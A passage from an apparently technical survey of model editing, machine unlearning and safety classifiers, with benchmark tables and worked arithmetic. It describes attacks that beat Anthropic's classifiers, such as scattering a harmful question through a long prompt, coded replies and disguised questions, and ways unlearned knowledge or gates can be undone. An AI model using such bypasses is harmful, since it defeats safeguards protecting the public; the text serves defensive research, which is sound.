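The RippleEdits benchmark tests both requirements. Singh ran it with 100 edits on GPT-J and Qwen2.5-7B. The comparison included a retrieval method that puts the relevant edit in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on consequences of the edit, which should change, and on other facts about the same subject, which should not.

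| Method | GPT-J: should change | GPT-J: should stay | Qwen: should change | Qwen: should stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.6 | 17.0 | 4.3 | 37.2 |
| Retrieval | 45.7 | 27.6 | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| ROME | 16.6 | 6.3 | 16.5 | 10.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 17.0 | 8.2 | 20.6 | 9.3 |
| WISE | 47.7 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 32.5 |
| INLAY | 31.3 | 5.1 | 34.6 | 17.0 |

Retrieval had the best overall scores, ahead of every editor, with 0.396 on GPT-J and 0.438 on Qwen. On GPT-J, WISE updated slightly more of the facts that follow from an edit than retrieval did, but it also changed most of the facts that should have stayed the same. On Qwen, WISE's results were close to the unedited model's, which may mean its router seldom chose the side memory.

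In this test, weight edits did worse than INLAY, a narrow gate that can only help when a consequence has the same answer as the edit. This is surprising because a model that really believed the Space Needle was in Paris would draw the conclusions itself. ROME's method suggests a reason. It searches for a value that makes the model output "Paris" in reply to one kind of prompt, and the search doesn't require that value to change the model's answer about the local currency. The edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues point out that the model stores "The Space Needle is in Seattle" separately from the statement that Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle, so changing both takes two edits.

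Retrieval probably does well because the model reads the new fact as text and can reason with it. But in Singh's CounterFact test on GPT-J, retrieval kept only 46% of neighboring facts intact, compared with 70% for ROME and almost 100% for WISE. Retrieval also relies on the model's ability to weigh a document against its memory, and Anand found that weight editing damages this ability. If a developer used both methods on one model, each batch of weight edits might make retrieval less reliable.

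A narrow gate can still handle some consequences of an edit if the system breaks a question into steps. To find the currency for Space Needle tickets, it would first look up where the Space Needle is, which triggers the edit placing it in Paris, and then look up which currency Paris uses, which doesn't trigger an edit. Singh's first version of this procedure answered only 5% of multi-step questions correctly, compared with 22.5% when the model answered without separate steps. The program required every step to match an edit and stopped when one did not, but most of the questions involved only one edited fact. After Singh let the model answer unmatched steps from its own knowledge, accuracy rose to 47.5%.

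## Unlearning by changing weights or intervening at run time

Unlearning removes information from a model without specifying what should take its place, unlike model editing, which replaces one answer with another. A company might want to remove a private person's biography, a copyrighted novel, or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Researchers use the term "unlearning" for two different aims.

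One aim of unlearning is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data to be removed. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls this data the forget set and the remaining data the retain set, and defines unlearning as making the model match one trained only on the retain set. Retraining from scratch would achieve this exactly, but it takes too much compute to repeat for every removal request.

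The other aim is a model that does not reveal the information, even if the information remains inside it. In practice, tests of hazardous knowledge measure whether a model meets this aim. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) want a model to stop answering questions about synthesizing anthrax but still explain how to culture yeast. They hope to remove the knowledge itself, so that a jailbreak cannot recover it, but their main measure is how many questions the model gets wrong.

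The two aims can call for different answers. If someone asks about an obscure novelist whose biography the model was supposed to unlearn, a refusal reveals nothing, but a model that had never seen the biography would probably guess. Such a model may also know some of the content from other sources. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026), a model retrained without certain news articles still scored 33.1 on questions about them, so a method that drives this score to zero removes more than what the model learned from those articles.

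### Two benchmarks

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model behaves as if it had never seen the data it was meant to unlearn. GPT-4 invented 200 authors for the test and wrote 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200, then apply an unlearning method to remove what it learned about 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because these authors are fictional, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else. Researchers can fine-tune a second model without the forgotten authors and use it as a reference.

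To compare the two models, TOFU computes a truth ratio for each question about a forgotten author:

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of a paraphrased right answer

A model that remembers the author gives a low ratio. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with the reference model's. If the p-value is above 0.05, the test finds no significant difference and the method passes. TOFU also measures utility, which combines performance on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts.

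WMDP, a benchmark from Li and colleagues, tests for hazardous knowledge with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security. Its writers asked about precursors and neighboring topics to avoid publishing dangerous information. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

### Gradient ascent and NPO

Ordinary training makes the right answer more probable. Gradient ascent, which *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes as one of the most widely adopted unlearning methods, reverses this on the forget set. If π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to question *x*, gradient ascent minimizes

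average of log π(*y*|*x*) over the forget set

This quantity has no lower limit. Zhang and colleagues show in a simple classifier that the training steps stay about the same size even after the model has stopped giving the answer. The weights keep changing, and the model becomes useless and produces gibberish.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), their alternative, compares the current probability of an answer with its original probability. With *r* as the ratio of the two, NPO minimizes

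average of (2/β) log(1 + *r*^β)

where β is a setting. Differentiating this shows that NPO multiplies each gradient-ascent step by

2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β)

The multiplier starts at 1, when *r* = 1, and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. For example, if β is 0.1 and each token of a 33-token answer has become half as likely, *r* is about one ten-billionth and the multiplier is 0.18. NPO therefore slows down on answers that have already become much less likely, while gradient ascent does not. Zhang and colleagues report that NPO was the first method to get reasonable results when forgetting half of TOFU.

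Most versions of both methods add a retain loss, which penalizes the model for changing on the retain set.

### RMU's pair of losses

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) acts on hidden states instead of answers. Li and colleagues first published a related method, CUT, which pushes hidden states on hazardous text toward those of a novice. They found the direction by subtracting the hidden state for "You are an expert at" a topic from the one for "You are a novice at" it. RMU uses a random direction instead. It trains the weights to minimize

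average of |*s* − *cu*|² over the forget set + λ × average of |*s* − *s*₀|² over the retain set

Here *s* is the model's hidden state at a chosen layer, *s*₀ is the original model's hidden state for the same text, *u* is a random vector of length 1, *c* is its scale, and λ is a weight. The forget term replaces the hidden states for hazardous text with a meaningless vector, and the retain term keeps all other hidden states as they were.

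On Zephyr-7B, CUT lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3% and on its computer security questions from 42.9% to 24.9%. Accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

### The condition hidden in the weights

Like weight edits, these permanent changes apply to every input. But the same weights have to satisfy both the forget loss and the retain loss, which is possible only if the network treats the two kinds of text differently. Training therefore teaches the model an implicit condition for when to apply the correction. In effect, the correction is self-limiting, and its boundary depends on the forget and retain sets.

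Li and colleagues found that CUT preserved college biology and college computer science but greatly reduced scores in virology and computer security, including on introductory knowledge. Their retain set was general text from Wikipedia, which did little to protect those subjects. They had also collected retain sets on biology and security, but the method worked better with text unlike the material being removed, because training on similar text could restore the knowledge.

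After unlearning, a single term from the forget set can make a model fail a harmless question. Huu-Tien, Thanh-Tung and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, replaced one wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the biology forget set. The right answer was still there, and an irrelevant option should if anything make a question easier. Yet accuracy fell by 19.0% with RMU and by 50.9% with one version of NPO. The researchers compare this to a backdoor, a trigger that an attacker plants during training to make a model misbehave, except that here the developers accidentally turn terms from the forget set into triggers.

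In gate terms, these are false firings, but there is no threshold that a developer could raise. Lowering *c* makes RMU less sensitive to stray words, though deeper layers need a large *c* for the unlearning to work at all. Huu-Tien and colleagues instead add random noise to the retain set's target hidden states during training, which makes the boundary less sharp. This recovered 34% of the lost accuracy for RMU and 82% for adaptive RMU. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) explains that adaptive RMU is a variant that adjusts *c* to the size of the forget set's hidden states.

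### Clamping features when a topic appears

Run-time methods leave the weights unchanged and apply a correction under an explicit condition. Several use sparse autoencoders and clamp features, which means overwriting a feature's value with a fixed number. In 2024, Farrell, Lau and Conmy clamped features related to bioweapons to a negative value wherever they were active. This damaged other abilities more than RMU did, apparently because such features are also active in harmless text.

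Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, published a revised method in March 2025 and tested it on Gemma-2-2B. Their most effective version, Refusal Clamp, works as follows:

1. Measure how often each feature is active in hazardous and in safe biology texts.
2. Discard features that are active in more than a tiny share of the safe text, such as 0.01% of tokens, and keep the ten that are most frequent in the hazardous text.
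3. At run time, check whether any of the ten exceeds 0.05.
4. If so, set a single other feature, which an automatic labeling system had associated with refusal, to −500.

The name is a little misleading, because the correction probably works by disrupting the model's computation rather than by making it refuse. If the label is correct, a large negative value should push the model away from refusal, and the corrected model produced gibberish when the researchers attacked it.

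Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), which Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* a month later, looks at the whole input before acting. It scores each feature by its average squared activation and selects those that are much stronger on the forget set than on the retain set. For each input, it then computes

ρ = tokens with at least one selected feature active / all tokens

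If ρ exceeds a threshold, DSG sets all the selected features to a large negative value at every token. Otherwise it changes nothing. Suppose the threshold is 0.2. A history question with selected features active at three of its 40 tokens has a ρ of 0.075, so the model answers normally. A question about modifying a virus, with selected features active at 15 of its 40 tokens, has a ρ of 0.375 and triggers the correction. One stray term in a long question therefore matters much less than it does for Refusal Clamp, which a single active feature triggers.

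Muhamed and colleagues usually set the threshold at the 95th percentile of ρ on the retain set, so the gate fires on about 5% of retain texts. If ordinary requests had the same distribution, it would fire wrongly on about 50,000 in every million.

Both groups compared their methods with RMU on WMDP's biology questions. All figures are percentages.

| Experiment | Method | WMDP biology | MMLU subjects |
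|---|---|---|---|
| Khoriaty and colleagues | Unmodified | 58.6 | 57.1 |
| | RMU | 31.5 | 58.3 |
| | Refusal Clamp | 27.2 | 53.5 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Unmodified | 100 | 100 |
| | RMU | 50.0 | 99.5 |
| | Clamping without DSG's gate (Farrell and colleagues) | 59.2 | 99.0 |
| | DSG | 29.6 | 99.3 |

Muhamed and colleagues counted only questions that the unmodified model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options, which left 522 of the 1,273 biology questions. Their figures measure how much secure knowledge each method removed, so RMU's 50.0% isn't comparable with its 31.5% in the other experiment.

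Refusal Clamp removed more of the targeted knowledge than RMU but did more harm elsewhere. Khoriaty and colleagues combine the two effects in one score, which is slightly higher for Refusal Clamp (0.82) than for RMU (0.81). They measured the harm on MMLU questions about history, geography, human aging and computer science. A gated correction can't lower scores in those subjects unless the gate fires on them, so the loss of 3.6 points is evidence that the gate fired wrongly on questions far from biology. The comparison may slightly favor Refusal Clamp, which had safe biology texts to learn from while RMU had only general text.

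DSG's result is stronger because Muhamed and colleagues compared the methods at nearly equal losses in MMLU accuracy. For each method, they chose the settings that removed the most hazardous knowledge while keeping at least 99% of MMLU accuracy. They also tested the gate separately by using the same features without the check on the whole input. Strong clamping then removed the hazardous knowledge but also lowered MMLU accuracy, which stayed above 99% when the check was used. The version without the check still acted only where a feature was active, so this experiment compares two kinds of gate, one that works token by token and one that considers context.

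Neither average includes virology, where CUT did much of its damage. These results therefore show that DSG does not harm the model's answers about history, but a student who asks a harmless question about viruses might still get a bad answer.

The labels of an autoencoder's features can also replace the forget set. Muhamed and colleagues searched a public catalog of feature descriptions for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity" and used the 20 most relevant features for each. With a suitable threshold, this method also removed more knowledge than RMU did. They found the best thresholds, 60% of tokens for biology and 20% for cybersecurity, by trying several values, so a developer with no test data would have to guess.

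### GUARD-IT

GUARD-IT, which Turani and colleagues published in May 2026, steers the hidden states without an autoencoder. Its preparation takes between one and eleven minutes on a single graphics processor and involves no training:

1. Convert each document in the forget set into a vector with a small sentence encoder, a separate model that gives similar vectors to texts on similar topics.
2. Group these vectors into clusters and record the center of each.
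3. Run the documents through the language model and average the hidden states for each cluster, at a layer about a quarter of the way up. Compute one such average for the whole retain set.

Clustering matters because a single average over many topics can cancel out the directions that distinguish them.

At run time, the sentence encoder converts the user's question into a vector. If its cosine similarity to any cluster's center is at least 0.55, the gate fires. Otherwise the question goes to the unmodified model. When the gate fires, the method averages the hidden-state vectors of the matching clusters into *p* and removes the part that *p* shares with the retain average *r*:

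*v* = *p* − (*p*·*r* / |*r*|²)*r*

It then rescales *v* to the typical length of a hidden state, subtracts a fraction α of it from the current hidden state, and rescales the result to the current state's original length. The correction rotates the hidden state but preserves its length, because a change in length could disrupt later layers.

In two dimensions, let *p* be (3, 4) and *r* be (4, 0), and suppose hidden states typically have length 5. Removing the part of *p* that lies along *r* leaves (0, 4), which the method rescales to (0, 5). With α = 0.2, it subtracts (0, 1). A hidden state of (3, 4) becomes (3, 3), and restoring its length gives about (3.5, 3.5), which is a turn of about 8 degrees from the original state.

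The gate never uses the language model's hidden states, so one gate can work with many models. It is also rather crude, since replacing its sentence encoder with BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, worked just as well. On TOFU, the gate fired on 1% of unrelated questions and 86% of questions about forgotten authors, so the other 14% reached the original model.

### Separating the gate from the intervention

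The GUARD-IT experiments come closest to a controlled comparison of always-on and gated correction, because Turani and colleagues changed parts of one method while keeping the model and the tests the same. They report utility and a forgetting score, both between 0 and 1. The forgetting score combines four measures of how readily the model would produce the original answer, and a higher score means the model is less likely to produce it. The table shows results for Llama 3.2 1B after removing 1% of the authors.

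| Version | Utility | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Reference model that never saw the authors | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| One vector applied to every input | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Same gate, with an instruction to refuse | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| GUARD-IT | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Applying one vector to every input destroyed the model's usefulness and made its answers largely incoherent. With the gate, utility stayed within 0.01 of the original in all six combinations of Llama model and forget set. The always-on version also lacks the clusters, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the gate made the difference, but two other results suggest that it did. With the clusters in place, lowering the gate's threshold to 0.3 or less made it fire on many unrelated questions, and utility fell as the steering got stronger. With the normal threshold, utility stayed at 0.60 at every layer and strength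 tested, although answers about the forgotten authors became less fluent.

Always-on steering did much less damage to the 3B model, where utility fell from 0.67 to 0.52 after removing 1% of the authors and to 0.54 after removing 5%. Braun and colleagues also found that larger models tolerate steering better. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the complete collapse at 1B is probably a poor predictor of how a large commercial model would respond.

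The other control keeps the gate and replaces the rotation with an instruction to refuse. It matched GUARD-IT's utility but scored only 0.13 on forgetting, compared with 0.68 for GUARD-IT. The gate therefore protects other behavior, and the intervention it triggers determines how much the model suppresses.

The size of that gap depends partly on how forgetting is measured. The forgetting score is based on the probability of the original answer, which an instruction to refuse hardly changes, whereas a user sees only the text of the reply. A reliable refusal could therefore withhold the information despite a low forgetting score. In this case, the small model may often have ignored the instruction. Its replies had an overlap of 0.80 with the original answers, compared with 0.86 to 0.90 for the original model and 0.50 for GUARD-IT. The overlap should have been far lower if the model had refused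 whenever the gate fired.

After unlearning with GUARD-IT, a model may give a false answer instead of refusing. TOFU includes an invented author whose father was a florist and whose mother developed games. After unlearning, the 3B model said that the father was a chef and the mother a florist, while the 8B model still gave the right answer. A model that had never seen the author might also invent parents. But if the unlearning request came from a real person, fluent false statements about their family could be worse than a refusal.

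### Where weight changes did better

Turani and colleagues compared GUARD-IT with 12 methods that change weights, some in more than one version. The table gives the harmonic mean of utility and forgetting for some of them after removing 1% or 5% of the authors. UNDIAL trains a model to match an adjusted version of its own output scores.

| Method | 1%, 3B model | 1%, 8B model | 5%, 3B model | 5%, 8B model |
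|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| RMU | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| UNDIAL | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| GUARD-IT | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

UNDIAL beat GUARD-IT on both models when there were more authors to forget, and the answers were about as fluent. It also did better on a 2B Qwen model with both forget sets, though the answers there were less coherent. But UNDIAL's results were less predictable. The 3B Llama model forgot almost nothing when UNDIAL was used to remove 1% of the authors, whereas GUARD-IT's forgetting score was at least 0.53 in every Llama test.

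RMU's poor results may be due more to its settings than to the method. Turani and colleagues ran it with the same scale and at the same layer in every model, but they chose GUARD-IT's layer and strength for Llama by trying many combinations. On WMDP's computer security questions, where they used RMU's published results, the two methods performed similarly. GUARD-IT lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy to 26.5%, with an MMLU score of 58.1%, and RMU lowered it to 28.2%, with an MMLU score of 57.5%.

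The run-time method has a clearer advantage when requests arrive one after another. When the researchers split the 5% forget set into ten successive requests, GUARD-IT's combined score stayed at 0.62 on the 1B model and 0.61 on the 3B model. Eight of the 16 combinations of weight-changing method and model size ended with a score of zero. As with sequences of edits, each weight update starts from a model that earlier updates have changed, whereas GUARD-IT recomputes its vectors from the original model.

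GUARD-IT passed TOFU's statistical test for whether a model seems never to have seen the data with a small forget set, but failed with a larger one. After removing 1% of the authors, its p-values were 0.77 and 0.92 on the two smaller models, but that forget set has only 40 questions, so the test can miss fairly large differences. With 200 questions, the p-values fell to 0.001 and 0.004, well below the 0.05 needed to pass. Two versions of NPO did pass at 1B, but their utility fell from 0.60 to 0.45 and 0.35.

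GUARD-IT can also suppress too much. On the news articles mentioned earlier, it scored 0.7 on questions about their content, far below the retrained model's 33.1. Excessive suppression is itself detectable. Turani and colleagues ran five tests for telling forgotten examples from unseen ones, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Scores on four of them fell from about 1.0 before unlearning to about 0.25 after, because the forgotten answers had become less likely than answers the model had never seen. Someone who knows this can reverse the test and score about 0.75.

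### Whether hiding knowledge is enough

The main objection to gated unlearning is that the knowledge remains in the model's weights. Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who has the weights can easily remove the clamping code. Turani and colleagues say that GUARD-IT has the same weakness, because deleting its stored vectors restores the original model. Neither method is therefore suitable for a model that the public can download.

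If the weights stay private, users can reach the model only through the company's servers, where the gate always runs. Hiding the knowledge can then be enough for a company that only needs its model not to reveal it. Being able to remove the correction can even be useful. Li and colleagues suggest serving an unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users such as virologists. A company with a run-time gate could provide both with one set of weights by switching the gate off for approved users.

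The objection also applies to many weight-based methods. Li and colleagues trained probes on CUT's hidden states and recovered hardly any of the lost answers, which they took as evidence that CUT does more than mask knowledge. But Huu-Tien and colleagues conclude that current methods hide knowledge instead of erasing it, and other researchers have brought supposedly unlearned knowledge back with further training or by storing the weights at lower precision. Changing the weights still has an advantage over a gate, because someone who downloads the model has to do some work to undo the change. And when a gate misses a question, the original model answers with its knowledge intact. GUARD-IT's gate misses 14% of questions about forgotten authors.

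Keeping the weights private doesn't settle whether a run-time intervention is enough for personal data. Zhang and colleagues cite European and Californian laws that require applications to support deleting information from training samples on request. GUARD-IT leaves that information in the weights and adds a store of vectors derived from it. Turani and colleagues say this store needs protection too. Courts may or may not accept this as deletion, but a company that promised a model without the person's data would have broken its promise.

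## Filtering outputs and rerouting requests

A filter controls which answers reach the user but leaves the model's knowledge intact. It uses a classifier separate from the model, so a company can retrain the classifier to deal with a new threat without changing the model. Like run-time unlearning, filtering works only while the company keeps the weights on its own servers.

### What the classifier reads and what happens when it fires

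An input classifier reads the prompt before the model answers, and an output classifier reads only the reply. An exchange classifier reads the reply together with the prompt, which helps when the reply is misleading on its own. For example, if a user has told the model to refer to chemicals as food flavorings, an output classifier sees only text that resembles a recipe.

According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026), the checks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. Any of these can trigger a fallback, so a user who asks for a summary of a folder could trigger one with a document they have never opened.

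When the gate fires, the system can cut off the reply, send a refusal or pass the request to a less capable model. For Claude Fable 5, the response depends on the product, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic's apps send a flagged request to an Opus model and tell the user which model answered. Developers who call Fable 5 from their own programs get a block by default, with a category of reason, and have to turn on the fallback themselves. The same false firing may therefore give an app user a somewhat weaker answer but make a program fail if it can't handle the block. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, mentions users whose harmless requests set off the safeguards, with some sessions stopping mid-task.

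### From written rules to a trained classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic builds a classifier from a constitution, a list in ordinary language of what to block and what to allow. Their example constitution, on chemical weapons, blocks help with acquiring, producing or weaponizing the most tightly controlled chemicals, and allows school chemistry, cooking and cleaning products. It also allows phishing scams, because they are outside this classifier's scope and other safeguards have to deal with them.

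The constitution becomes training data in several steps:

1. A model without safety training writes requests in every category on both lists, then writes harmful and harmless replies.
2. Another model filters out any refusals that slipped in.
3. Automated tools produce variations by translating and paraphrasing the examples or wrapping them in known jailbreaks.
4. The researchers add a pool of harmless requests and replies.
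5. They fine-tune a language model to tell the two classes apart.

The list of allowed topics prevents needless refusals, and including examples from it also improved the classifier's robustness to attacks by over 40%. A classifier that confuses cleaning products with weapons needs a high threshold to limit false positives, and a high threshold lets more attacks through.

Developers can change the gate's scope by editing the constitution, generating new data and retraining the classifier. Because the classifier learns from examples and only approximates the written rules, reading the constitution isn't enough to predict how it will handle a borderline request, and developers need tests to find out.

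### Scoring a reply as the model writes it

Chatbots display their replies word by word, so an output classifier has to assess a reply before it is complete. Sharma and colleagues train theirs to predict, after every token, whether the complete reply will be harmful. If the score passes the threshold, the system stops the reply. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the scores for four successive tokens would be 0.05, 0.20, 0.65 and 0.30. The system stops the reply at the third token, even though the fourth score would be back below the threshold.

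Because the highest score so far decides the outcome, longer replies are more likely to be stopped by mistake. If each token had a one in 100,000 chance of a random high score, the system would wrongly stop about 0.6% of 600-token replies. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the January 2026 successor, reduces this problem in its probes by averaging the raw scores of 16 consecutive tokens during training and using a similar moving average after training. A raw score *z* corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −4, the high-scoring token alone would give a probability of 99.97%, while the average score of −3.25 gives 3.7%.

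Another difficulty is that labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful reply may begin with the same polite sentence as a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the estimated probability of harm for that sentence toward 50%, since it is labeled harmful in one example and harmless in the other. *Constitutional Classifiers++* instead weights each token's error in proportion to *e*ᶻ, where *z* is the token's score. A token with a score of 3 then counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4, so the probe receives almost no penalty for treating the opening as harmless, but still receives a large penalty for a confident false alarm in a harmless reply.

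Stopping a reply helps only if it happens before the dangerous part. Sharma and colleagues checked this on 10,000 replies to jailbreaks by cutting each one where the classifier would have stopped it. In 1.17% of cases, the remaining text was already harmful. During their red-teaming, in which people tried to break the system, an error in the surrounding software also let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had fired, and one participant seemed for a while to have beaten it.

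### Controls that act on every output

The simplest always-on alternative is a token penalty, which many companies offer developers under the name "logit bias". Before the system picks the next token, it subtracts a fixed amount *b* from the score of each banned token. If a token had probability *p*, its new probability is

*pe*⁻ᵇ / (1 − *p* + *pe*⁻ᵇ)

With *b* = 5, a token with a probability of 50% falls to 0.7%. If the token had a probability of 0.01%, the penalty still removes nearly all of it, but the other tokens gain almost nothing and the text stays the same. A token penalty is therefore self-limiting, but it targets a piece of text, not a concept. A company that banned "sue" to prevent legal advice would also remove the word from a courtroom scene in a novel, while the model could still advise a tenant to take the landlord to court.

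A standing instruction works at the level of concepts. Developers put it in the system prompt, which the model reads before every conversation. They might write "If the user asks for legal advice, recommend a lawyer." The instruction is present on every input, and the model has to determine when the condition applies. There is no separate score or threshold to adjust.

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, showed how such an instruction can affect answers on other topics. On the social network X, it began answering unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's earnings, with remarks about claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt of the version that replies on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Its statement did not give the wording, so it's unclear whether the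 instruction lacked a condition or the model ignored one. If the system had inserted the instruction only after detecting a question about South Africa, the baseball question would most likely have received a normal answer.

xAI responded by promising to publish Grok's prompts and to review changes to them, which is easier with a prompt than with weights because people can read it. Standing instructions are also quick to deploy. When tests of Claude Mythos 5, which shares its weights with Fable 5, showed worse responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm, as well as some weaknesses in child safety, Anthropic largely dealt with both by updating the system prompt of its claude.ai app. Anthropic is working on a fix in training for later models. Until then, developers who build their own products on the model have to write their own instructions.

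Refusal training changes the weights so that the model itself declines harmful requests. Sharma and colleagues compared it with classifiers on a random 10% of their red-teaming prompts. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Safeguards | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and an input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, an input classifier and an output classifier | 0.5% |

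This comparison puts refusal training at a disadvantage because participants had often reworded the questions until they sounded innocent. The rewording is also why even the model without safeguards gave a sufficiently harmful answer only 16% of the time. A second test used automatically generated jailbreaks and kept only those that worked on a model without safety training. These got past refusal training 86% of the time and past the classifiers less than 5%. The researchers had also tried training the model directly on successful attacks, but what it learned didn't carry over reliably, for example from ordinary text to code.

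Refusal training, an always-on correction, has side effects too. Of 1,000 chemistry-related conversations from WildChat, the trained model refused 3.6%, and the classifier gate blocked another 3.4%. The two work together, since the model may still refuse a request that the gate misses.

### Testing the first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by an input and an output classifier. About 183 actively participated, for an estimated total of 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval roughly 3,200 to 7,400). They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Prizes went up to $15,000, and payouts totaled $95,000.

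None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, even though an answer needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nine reports succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report succeeded on more than five. The most successful attackers disguised their questions as harmless ones or obtained very long replies, which the automated grader gave points for their length. The researchers think many of these replies would have been much less useful than their scores imply.

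But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. That comes close to an always-on refusal, so it would be surprising if the prototype were easy to bypass.

Later classifiers refused far fewer requests. One pair, built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and limited to chemical weapons, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. This figure came from 19 of 5,000 sampled conversations, so the true increase could easily be 0.2 or 0.6 points. Running the pair added 23.7% to the compute needed to produce answers. It was tested only against automated attacks, whereas people had spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, which refused 44% of traffic. An improved classifier that covered the original range of weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic and did better than the prototype on the recorded human attacks, but those attacks had not been designed to defeat it.

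### Combining two gates

With an input and an output classifier, the system blocks an exchange if either one fires. It could instead require both to fire. Suppose each classifier misses 10% of harmful requests and wrongly fires on 1% of ordinary ones, and their errors are independent. If either classifier can block an exchange, a harmful request gets through only when both miss it, which happens in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. An ordinary request gets through only when neither fires, so the system blocks 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% of them. If both classifiers have to fire, the system misses 1 − 0.9² = 19% of harmful requests and blocks 0.01² = 0.01% of ordinary ones. The table applies these rates to a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful.

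| Rule | Harmful requests missed | Ordinary requests blocked | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gate | 10% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 |
| Either gate fires | 1% | 1.99% | 990 | 19,880 |
| Both gates fire | 19% | 0.01% | 810 | 100 |

The best rule depends on how much harm a miss does, *h*. In the worked example from the cost formula, a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false firing. Blocking only if both gates fire does the least harm in that case, about 0.010 per request, compared with 0.015 for one gate and 0.020 for blocking if either fires. If a miss does more than about 110 times as much harm as a false firing, blocking if either fires does the least harm. Misses involving weapons of mass destruction are well beyond that point, which explains Anthropic's choice.

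Real gates tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they learned from the same data. With a correlation of ρ between their misses, the chance that both miss a harmful request is

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

and the same formula with *f* in place of *m* gives the chance that both fire wrongly on an ordinary one.

| Correlation | Either: missed | Either: wrongly blocked | Both: missed | Both: wrongly blocked |
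|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.99% | 19% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.495% | 14.5% | 0.505% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 10% | 1% |

If the two gates' errors were independent, the second gate would catch nine tenths of the requests that the first one misses. At a correlation of 0.5, it catches fewer than half. The rule that requires both gates to fire loses even more of its advantage, because its false firings are fifty times as frequent as they would be with independent errors. With perfect correlation, the second gate only adds expense. Attackers probably increase the correlation, because a disguise that makes a request look harmless to one classifier is likely to work on a similar one.

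Developers can also average the two gates' raw scores. Suppose each gate fires when its score is above zero, and one gives an exchange a 3 while the other gives it a −1. The "either" rule would block the exchange and the "both" rule would let it through. Averaging gives 1 because it takes into account each gate's confidence, which was higher for the first than for the second.

### Putting a cheap gate in front of an expensive one

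Anthropic's red-teamers found two kinds of attack that worked against the first system. One scattered pieces of a harmful question through a long harmless prompt, and the other had the model reply in a code that made sense only alongside the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* therefore replaced the input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which increased the compute needed for the safeguards by 50%.

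The next two systems reduced the compute needed by using a cascade, in which a first gate that takes little compute checks every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate second gate. A cascade blocks an exchange only if both gates flag it, so it has the weakness of the "both" rule, and anything the first gate misses gets through. The first gate therefore has to be very sensitive. Suppose it misses 1% of harmful requests and flags 5.5% of ordinary ones, and the second gate has the 10% and 1% error rates used above. If their errors are independent, the cascade misses 10.9% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.055% of ordinary ones. The second gate by itself would miss 10% and wrongly block 1%, about 18 times as many. In the cascade, it also has to check only a small part of the traffic.

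In the final system, the first check is a probe on the hidden states of the guarded model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe adds very little computation, whereas a separate classifier would have to process the full input, which was about 19,300 tokens per request in an earlier sample from Claude.ai. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter open model takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations per token.

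The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system computes

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

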